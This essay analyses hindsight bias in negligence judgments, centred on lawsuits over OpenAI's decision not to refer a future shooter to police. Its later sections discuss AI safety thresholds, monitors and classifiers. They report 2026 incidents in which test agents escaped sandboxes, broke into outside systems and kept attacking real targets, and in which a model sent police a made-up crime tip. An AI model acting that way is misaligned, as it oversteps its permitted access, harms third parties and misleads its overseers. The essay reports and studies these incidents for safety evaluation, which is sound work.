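This is close to the break-even rule for referrals, and it shows how hindsight bias can change a verdict. Suppose again that a massacre is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that a referral has a one in five chance of preventing it. If a user had a 0.3 per cent chance of attacking, a referral would have avoided 0.003 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 0.6 units of harm on average and caused about 1 unit, so staying silent was reasonable. A juror who knows about the killings and puts the chance at 3 per cent will get 6 units and find the company negligent, having applied the formula correctly to an inflated probability.

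### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American courts don't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, whose facts Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he needed confinement and told the campus police, orally and in writing. Officers detained him briefly, found him rational and released him once he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

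Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or "should determine", that a patient is seriously dangerous to another person must use reasonable care to protect that person.

The words "should determine" can let hindsight in, because applying them means working out what a therapist ought to have foreseen. That wasn't necessary for Poddar's clinicians, who had predicted violence. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result, wanted to limit the duty to therapists who had made such a prediction. The majority kept the wider duty but cautioned that proving, with the help of hindsight, that a therapist judged wrongly is not enough to establish negligence.

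People who cite *Tarasoff* against OpenAI often overlook that the clinicians called the police. The case supports a legal duty to act on a known threat, but it is also one in which officers met the future killer and released him.

California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985, making a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. A 2013 amendment replaced "warn and protect" with "protect". According to Lior, 29 states now impose such a duty, 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four have neither rule.

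Nothing in the public record shows that Van Rootselaar's messages of June 2025 named a victim. If they didn't, a Californian therapist who had read the same messages and stayed silent would probably not be liable under the statute. The plaintiffs therefore want a company whose reviewers never met the user to have a wider duty than therapists do. But the statute covers only psychotherapists, so a court could recognise a duty for AI companies without the same limits.

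Lior thinks such a duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists in one respect, because a therapist has to break a professional confidence to warn anyone, while AI companies have much weaker obligations of secrecy. But Lior also points out that content reviewers aren't clinicians, that violent talk online often has no identifiable target, and that a duty that depends on what a company knows gives it a reason to look less closely.

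Lior's article also shows how easily knowing the outcome can influence a legal argument. It calls the warning signs at Tumbler Ridge "clear" soon after noting that nobody had released the exact content of the chats. It also discusses Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who used Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself. His account drew 38 flags in five weeks, which the article treats as ample warning to Google, but the significance of that number depends on how many users collect as many flags and come to no harm.

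### A flood, a bakery and a dangerous patient

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can make the foresight judgement that negligence law requires. They played a half-hour tape, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no ships use the river. Without an operator, ice and debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood.

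One group heard the case as a planning hearing before the first winter. The other two heard it as a trial held after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In both versions, the same actors played matching parts and six witnesses appeared in the same order. All the students had to compare the chance of a flood with a critical percentage the researchers had derived from Hand's formula.

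According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 per cent of the students at the hearing before the flood said that the city should hire an operator. Of those at the trial after the flood, 56.9 per cent said that the city should have hired one.

These shares are about 6 of 25 students and 29 of 51. Because the groups are small, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Part of the gap may also be reasonable, since six witnesses left doubt about the chance of a flood, and the flood itself is some evidence of how likely it was.

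In one of the two trial groups, the judge told the students about the influence of hindsight and asked them to consider how else things could have turned out. These instructions made no significant difference. The group was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but Fischhoff's students also did little better when he told them to ignore the outcome.

Another experiment is much closer to OpenAI's situation. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) asked 297 community residents to read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. In some versions the patient became violent, in others the patient did not, and in others the story gave no outcome. People who read that the patient became violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable.

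The study's abstract relates the result to an earlier estimate by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham that knowing an outcome may change the verdict of as many as 18 to 27 per cent of people judging an unfamiliar kind of case. On a jury of twelve, that would be two or three people. Neither experiment shows whether jury deliberation would reduce the bias or spread it.

### When the estimate moves but the verdict doesn't

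Judges show hindsight bias even though they have more practice than jurors at setting information aside. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges. Each judge read about a prisoner who had appealed a penalty for filing a frivolous lawsuit, and learned one of three results of the appeal. Asked which result had been most likely beforehand, judges tended to choose the one they had just read. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a study that also found the bias in judges' negligence decisions.

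But the same three researchers found an exception in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011). They asked roughly 900 judges whether the police had enough evidence to justify a search. Some had to decide before the search, as when an officer applies for a warrant, and others after it had turned up incriminating evidence. The judges who knew what the police had found gave higher estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed, but they ruled much the same way as the judges who didn't know.

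Laypeople do worse with similar cases. Kamin and Rachlinski cite a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and adults called for jury service judged a suit over an illegal search. Participants were more sympathetic to the person searched if the police had found nothing, although the legality of a search doesn't depend on what it uncovers.

Two other studies also found that hindsight affected probability estimates but found no such effect on judgments of negligence. In *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, 235 psychiatrists reviewed cases of patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Half of them learned that a suicide or homicide had followed soon after the patient's release. Those psychiatrists estimated a higher risk at the time of release, but they were not significantly more likely to call the care negligent. The researchers called this "a somewhat reassuring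 result", according to *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*. Dixon (2025), in a student thesis titled *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, found the same pattern among mock jurors judging the parents of young people who commit mass shootings.

| Study | Who judged what | Did the estimated risk rise? | Did the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
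| Kamin and Rachlinski | Students, a city that skipped a precaution | Yes | Yes |
| Labine and Labine | Residents, therapists with dangerous patients | Yes | Yes |
| *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* | Psychiatrists, other psychiatrists' care | Yes | No |
| Dixon | Mock jurors, parents of a shooter | Yes | No |
| Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) | Judges, police searches | Yes | No |

One possible explanation is that the bias affects a verdict mainly when the verdict depends on an estimate of risk. The students in the drawbridge experiment had to compare a probability with a fixed number, so an inflated probability led directly to a finding of negligence. Judges who rule on searches can compare the facts with many precedents, and psychiatrists can ask whether a colleague did what psychiatrists normally do. This explanation can't be complete, because Dixon's mock jurors had no such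 standard, while the anaesthesiologists whom Caplan and colleagues tested had one and still let the injury affect their ratings. Some of the studies that found no effect on verdicts may have been unable to detect a small one.

If the explanation is even partly right, it is bad for OpenAI, because "credible and imminent" is an estimate of risk expressed in words, and no body of precedent shows how to apply it to a chat log.

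### The law's own protections

Rachlinski argued in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) that courts had long ago adopted rules that limit the harm hindsight bias causes, though judges rarely describe them that way.

One of these rules is deference to custom. Doctors can usually defend themselves by showing that they followed the normal practice of their profession. Other doctors developed that practice without knowing how the plaintiff's case would end, so it gives the jury a standard that the outcome hasn't influenced. In most other fields, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Hand held in 1932, in a case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can lag behind in safety. OpenAI could compare its test with those of other AI companies, but these are a few young firms that all prefer to avoid controversy, so their practices are a much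 weaker standard than those of the medical profession.

A company's own written policy is not custom, but it predates the harm, so a jury can ask whether staff followed it. That could help or hurt OpenAI. If the investigators concluded that the threat was both credible and imminent and managers overruled them, OpenAI's own test would be strong evidence against it.

The business judgment rule gives much stronger protection. Courts won't second-guess a decision by company directors who were properly informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, even if the decision lost a lot of money. But the rule protects directors from claims by or on behalf of their own company, and the people of Tumbler Ridge are not suing as shareholders. A legislature could give similar protection to companies whose trained staff review a case and record their reasons. The allegation that OpenAI stayed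 silent to protect its image would then be central, because a decision made for that reason would lose the protection.

Courts can also split a trial into stages. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a 1989 proposal by Wexler and Schopp to have jurors decide whether a psychiatrist was negligent before they learn what the patient did. Courts commonly try liability and damages separately, and some research suggests that this makes juries less likely to find liability. Hiding the outcome from jurors would be unprecedented, and they would guess from the existence of a trial that something terrible had happened. It would not work for Tumbler Ridge, since any juror is likely to have heard of the killings.

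No general rule settles whether a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for handling such information "in a scattershot fashion". By Sanchirico's reasoning, the killings are fair evidence of what OpenAI's reviewers saw, but only while the reviewers' file stays hidden. A judge would therefore have good grounds to treat the outcome differently once the jury has the file.

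According to Rachlinski, if these protections fail, negligence works much like strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. This needn't make a factory too cautious, because it pays for its own precautions and has no reason to buy those that cost more than they save. But harmless users bear much of the burden of a chatbot company's false alarms, so the company has the same reason as the banks in Takáts's model to report too many people.

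### Is O'Leary's statement an admission?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police "if it were discovered today", a statement that a lawyer for the families would want a jury to hear.

The rule against hearsay wouldn't exclude it, because American courts treat what a company's officer says about company business as the company's own statement. A more serious obstacle is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which prevents plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove negligence. Without that rule, a company that fixed a danger after an accident would give its opponents evidence. The fix may also reflect what the company learned from the accident, which the jury is supposed to ignore.

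Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm. O'Leary's letter indicates that OpenAI made at least some of its changes before the attack on 10 February, and the rule would not exclude evidence of them. The plaintiffs therefore have an interest in finding out when reviewers began to use the new criteria.

Courts also disagree about whether the rule covers a company's analysis of what went wrong as well as the repair itself, and O'Leary's sentence contains some of both. A judge could admit the sentence for another purpose, for instance if OpenAI disputed that a workable rule could have caught the account. The judge could also exclude it because jurors would give it far too much weight.

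Jurors could easily hear the sentence as an admission of fault, but its literal meaning is only that a new rule would lead to a different result. The old rule could still have been reasonable in June 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The first seven suits by families against OpenAI reached the federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more followed on 2 September, with survivors among the plaintiffs (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia and the local school board filed another on 21 September, the thirty-eighth by the count in Sharma's briefing *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The briefing was researched with the help of Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The province wants to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care and a new school, but has not named a sum.

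Its complaint has eight claims, under the same headings and in the same order as the first eight in a suit by the family of the murdered educational assistant. Sharma notes that this is a sign of coordination between the lawyers and adds nothing to the evidence. Five of the claims show how much remains unsettled:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | What they would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
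| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but leaders refused | That a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* extends to an AI company |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse | That the law treats a chatbot like a car or a gun that someone lends to a dangerous person |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying the service knowing what she might do | Actual knowledge and intent |
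| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly | That the authorities or the public relied on this |
| Defective design | ChatGPT validated users to keep them engaged and did not reliably refuse | That a safer design was feasible |

Only the claim about warning the police depends mainly on the decision of June 2025. The entrustment and design claims draw heavily on what happened on the second account, so the chats on that account could be proper evidence for those claims but irrelevant to the referral decision. A jury hearing all the claims together would have to consider the chats for the entrustment and design claims and disregard them when judging the referral decision. The undertaking claim has a problem with dates, because if OpenAI first told the public about police referrals in August 2025, nobody could have relied on that promise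 in June, although people could have relied on it afterwards.

The province alleges that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). To win, a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had acted properly, which is a stronger claim than "could have". The invented one in six chance from the discussion of preventability would not be enough to win, even if it was reason enough to call the police. A company can therefore make a terrible decision and still escape liability. Hindsight may also help the plaintiffs on this point, because people who imagine the call being made tend to imagine it working.

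In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing first that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involve the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The province's attorney general at the time answered that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn the police. It has taken the same position in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

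Where the case is tried could affect how much the outcome influences the verdict. British Columbia has asked for a jury in California, whereas civil juries are uncommon in Canada. The province's Apology Act also makes an apology inadmissible as proof of fault, even if the words admit fault. Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. That letter would be easier to use as evidence in San Francisco, because the federal rules that apply there have no general equivalent to the Act.

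In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when a psychiatrist may reveal a dangerous client's confidences to protect the public. It required a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The court explained that "imminent" implies a sense of urgency, which can concern a threat some time in the future. On that reading, the eight months between the review and the attack would not show that the danger failed to meet OpenAI's test. However, the case permitted disclosure and did not create a duty to disclose.

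No court had ruled on the merits by early December. Corley's order of 3 December dealt only with secrecy. The Canadian Press reports that she found OpenAI had given no specific, compelling reason to seal all the chats, many of which the press had already described. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything.

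She also found that OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT is covered by the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages. The Act lets a provider voluntarily give messages to the police in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI may have insisted on imminence partly because of that exception. If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, the company had more freedom to report Van Rootselaar than a cautious lawyer would have assumed.

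### Proposals for a duty to report

Legislatures could settle the question of duty for future cases. US federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but it doesn't require them to search for it. Lior's *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), which is a scholar's proposal and not a bill, calls for a narrow duty to warn about violence. The duty would arise only after software has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case.

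British Columbia's attorney general wrote to Canada's federal ministers in 2026 proposing changes to the Criminal Code "to ensure a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", according to Sharma. As of September this was a provincial request, and only the federal Parliament can amend the Code. OpenAI's commitments to Ottawa after the attack are promises by the company.

Lior's trigger would identify the decisions that a court may examine, but it wouldn't set how strong the evidence must be. In the invented example of a billion users, reviewers read the chats of a million harmless people, and nobody wants the police to hear about all of them. Lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold or leave juries to choose one after each tragedy.

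They could instead follow the 17 states that permit but don't require therapists to report. That would protect a company that reports in good faith without pushing it to report everyone. It would also leave victims' families with no claim when a company ignores an obvious threat.

A mandatory duty modelled on California's statute would leave less room for hindsight, because a jury can check whether the record contains a serious threat against an identifiable victim without estimating how likely an attack was. But such a rule might well not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. A looser rule based on credible risk would cover more people like her, although juries would then have to estimate that risk after learning what the user did.

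## How should a threshold be judged when no disaster has happened?

Juries see a threshold only after it has failed, but the people who set it have to judge it while nothing has gone wrong, when outcome bias makes it look better. On 9 February 2026, the day before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar would have looked correct, although it was the same decision as after the attack.

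Baron and Hershey's students thought better of a gamble when it won, and people also judge carelessness more kindly when it ends well. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes how business students, NASA staff and space contractors assessed a fictional project manager who had skipped a peer review and ignored a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused trouble, and the craft kept working only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. People thought as well of the manager when luck saved the mission as when it went smoothly.

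Researchers use "near miss" for an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. (A "miss" here is not a false negative.) In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organisations count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. They tested this with a simulated Mars rover. Participants learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 per cent likely and would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. According to the 2011 article, three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

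Surviving earlier storms is some evidence that a rover is sturdy, so a person who doubted the 40 per cent figure could reasonably have lowered it. But both groups said they knew the risk was 40 per cent. The near-miss group was simply more comfortable with it. (Driving on is also easier when the rover is imaginary.)

Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who see it as a disaster that did not occur take more risks afterwards, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred take more precautions. According to an article that AIHA, an association for workplace health professionals, published about the research, the first interpretation is more common, and "near misses look to most people like false alarms"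 until something bad happens.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight, although the design allowed for no such damage.

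In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damage to a seal on the space shuttle. Each time they found damage, they looked for the cause, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk for the next flight. When that flight returned, their idea of normal damage had changed, and they compared later damage with that instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, hardly anyone broke a rule, and the amount of damage that would have stopped a launch rose in small steps without anyone deciding on the total increase.

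On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had seen gas leak past an O-ring seal on a warm flight as well as a cold one, which made their case look weak. The presidential commission on the accident later compared all 24 earlier flights and found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The pattern is hard to see from the damaged flights alone.

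Vaughan knew the outcome when she wrote. The shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and most of the risks that NASA accepted on those parts never killed anyone. At the time, normalising a danger can look just like learning that something is harmless. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone has a reason for confidence other than the lack of a disaster so far. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to feel safe about the next.

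In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing seven people. Investigators found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The original specification ruled out such strikes, but NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA had kept flying. The board's report, to which Vaughan contributed, drew an explicit parallel with Challenger.

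### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, the clean record would be surprising, so the highest value of *p* that fits the record at 95 per cent confidence solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large *n* the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

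Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk per flight at 3/24, or 12.5 per cent (the exact calculation gives 11.7). The record was therefore consistent with losing a crew on one flight in nine, but also with a very safe shuttle. Some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000. To support that with a clean record alone, they would have needed 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for about 820 years. The shuttle flew safely 87 times between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which lowered the limit only to 3.4 per cent.

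Even these limits hold only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were near freezing, far colder than on any previous launch, so *n* was zero for those conditions.

The same problems arise with AI. Suppose a company runs an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code) a million times and sees no serious damage. The rule puts the risk at no more than three in a million per run. At that limit, the company could still expect 150 serious incidents if it made 50 million runs the next year. If its monitors would detect only half of all incidents, the limit doubles. If the million runs were really 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and each task either always goes wrong or never does, the company has only 1,000 independent trials and the limit rises to 0.3 per cent. If it switches to a more capable model, the old record may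 be of little use for estimating the new model's risk.

### Thresholds for harms that are still rare or unseen

Nobody has seen chatbots help people make biological weapons on any scale, so a developer can't learn where to put a threshold from past attacks. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against such misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. A company that waited for an incident would have had better data, but the harm from the incident would have far outweighed that benefit.

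Developers tune these safeguards using test cases and the number of false alarms that users will tolerate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless questions. The researchers then built a more practical second version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer system wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. That is about 500 refusals per million, whereas the second version added about 3,800 per million.

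These figures combine a false-alarm rate measured on real users with a sensitivity measured on artificial attacks. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. Skilled and persistent people may therefore succeed more often than the average over artificial attacks suggests. However, these participants were volunteers competing for a prize, so their results may not show how terrorists would perform either.

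A long period without an attack would be limited evidence that a biological-weapons safeguard works, because harmless chats, such as questions about cooking, don't test it. If ten groups had seriously tried to get help and all had failed, the equation above would still allow a success rate of up to 26 per cent for such attempts, however many billions of other chats had taken place.

Comparing harms, as in the rule for referrals, can still give a rough answer because a needless refusal does so little harm. Suppose someone thinks a biological attack is a billion times as bad as a needless refusal, and that refusing has a one in ten chance of preventing it. They should want the software to refuse any question with more than a one in 100 million chance of leading to an attack. Confirming from past records that a type of question is safer than that would take 300 million such questions without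 an attack, so the choice has to rest on what experts know about weapons and attackers.

In a 2025 review of biases in AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang warn that people may underestimate unprecedented risks because they can't recall an example, and that vivid headlines can make AI seem more dangerous than it is. A developer without a record of incidents is exposed to both errors.

Agent monitors produce much larger numbers, which are easy to read too much into. AiNews reports that an OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents and found no scheming or sabotage in real use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, says monitoring of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found it getting around restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of responses and being clearly dishonest in under 0.0002 per cent. These results include only what the monitors caught, and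 OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that such monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

The rule of three, applied to ten million clean runs, would put the risk of sabotage below about one in three million per run. But that limit covers only the kind of work the monitor watched, and the worst incident OpenAI has disclosed happened outside that work.

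### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents but had not switched on those monitors for these tests.

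Warnings came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, and again on 4 July, when heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the known route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. An OpenAI alert led to their discovery on 19 July.

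The outage may only partly resemble the O-ring case, in which people took a near miss for a solved problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or grasp what the agents' messages meant. If so, they could not have become complacent about that warning. Similarly, NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear of the Thiokol engineers' objections. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Judging how obvious those signals were in May would require knowing how many other oddities OpenAI's teams saw that month that came to nothing.

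OpenAI did not treat the limited damage as proof that its safeguards were adequate. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This much lower threshold for stopping an agent is sensible because a needless pause wastes only some computing time.

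OpenAI's evidence that its new monitoring works is less convincing. The company says its current system would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but also that it used hindsight during the investigation to make its monitor better at detecting this type of behaviour. If it tested the improved monitor, the result has the same weakness as O'Leary's assurance that the company would now refer Van Rootselaar.

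On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests, and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had left them connected to the internet. In September, after a fuller analysis, Anthropic withdrew that verdict and also blamed the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly.

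One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it carried on attacking most of the time when Anthropic's researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run. The researchers concluded that the good ending "may have been a lucky outcome", even though it looked like a safeguard working.

AI developers can rerun a near miss and count how often it ends in disaster, whereas NASA could not refly its 24 missions to find out how often luck had saved them. Rerunning a near miss comes close to judging a safeguard independently of what happened the first time, but a model may act differently when it recognises a simulation. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment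 was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

The incident rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, involving seven runs, but in most of those transcripts the model may never have had an opportunity to attack anything real. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Neither figure predicts behaviour in ordinary use, where people rarely ask for a cyberattack and more safeguards are running.

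Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, another system would have blocked two, and new monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying one. Blocking all three is encouraging, but by the equation above, the classifiers could still miss up to 63 per cent of such incidents.

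The smaller incidents are a better test of the companies' attitude because they are easier to dismiss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, all with "minimal real-world impact". In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden several kinds of action but not submitting forms. The tip did no harm because it was flagged as spam on the recipient's end. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

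Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier attacks, which seems fair, since inventing a tip is less serious than breaking into a company. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which shows that it did not take low damage as proof of safety.

OpenAI's smaller cases are harder to interpret. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company found no sign of a compromise at the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose public pages its agents had visited. They also report that Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. We can take some reassurance about the website's security from that failure, but we learn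 little from it about the agents or the safeguards that let them try.

After reporters revealed that agents had also used a wiki in unintended ways, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Of these statements, this one comes closest to Vaughan's pattern, in which a new anomaly seems acceptable because it resembles old ones. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports from the previous six months.

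Such disclosures can't yet support a comparison between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company published. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. The head of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far don't cover events like these.

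Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the chain of thought of Astra, a newer model, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. A year without incidents under those monitors would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for Astra than for earlier models.

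## How can a review after a tragedy be fair and still find faults?

To find out whether a model had stopped its attack by luck, Anthropic's researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run. Investigators can't restart the June 2025 review of Van Rootselaar's account, but they can mix the same file with files from users who hurt no one, give them all to people who don't know what she did, and see what those people decide. This takes a lot of work, so an easier method is worth looking for first.

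### What reduces hindsight bias

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias does not make a review fair. The judge's warning made no significant difference in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment, and Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warnings have "no discernible effect", although helping people reconstruct how things looked earlier might do some good. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence compares biases of this kind with optical illusions, because people in the experiments it reviewed could not correct for them even after a briefing.

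A more recent experiment is a little more encouraging. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had people judge the same scenarios several times under different instructions. When people first judged a scenario with hindsight and then judged it as if in foresight, their estimates fell. So people can partly correct for hindsight, at least when the scenario has no personal meaning for them.

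Roese and Vohs think the most reliable remedy for hindsight bias is to "consider the opposite", which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who had read the results of scientific studies to explain how the studies could have come out the other way. This reduced their bias but did not remove it. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues gave clinicians a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then told them which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less bias than those who did not. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, imagining any other outcome helps about as much as imagining the opposite one, but there is little evidence that the method improves doctors' reasoning in practice.

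Asking for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. In the second experiment of *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had 79 students read Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war. Some also read that one side had won, and some of those had to list ways the other side could have won. All the students then estimated how likely one side had been to win, and those who knew the winner tried to answer as if they didn't.

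| What the students did | Average probability of victory |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48.3% |
| Read who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Read who won, listed 2 ways the other side could have won | 54.3% |
| Read who won, tried to list 10 ways | 68.0% |

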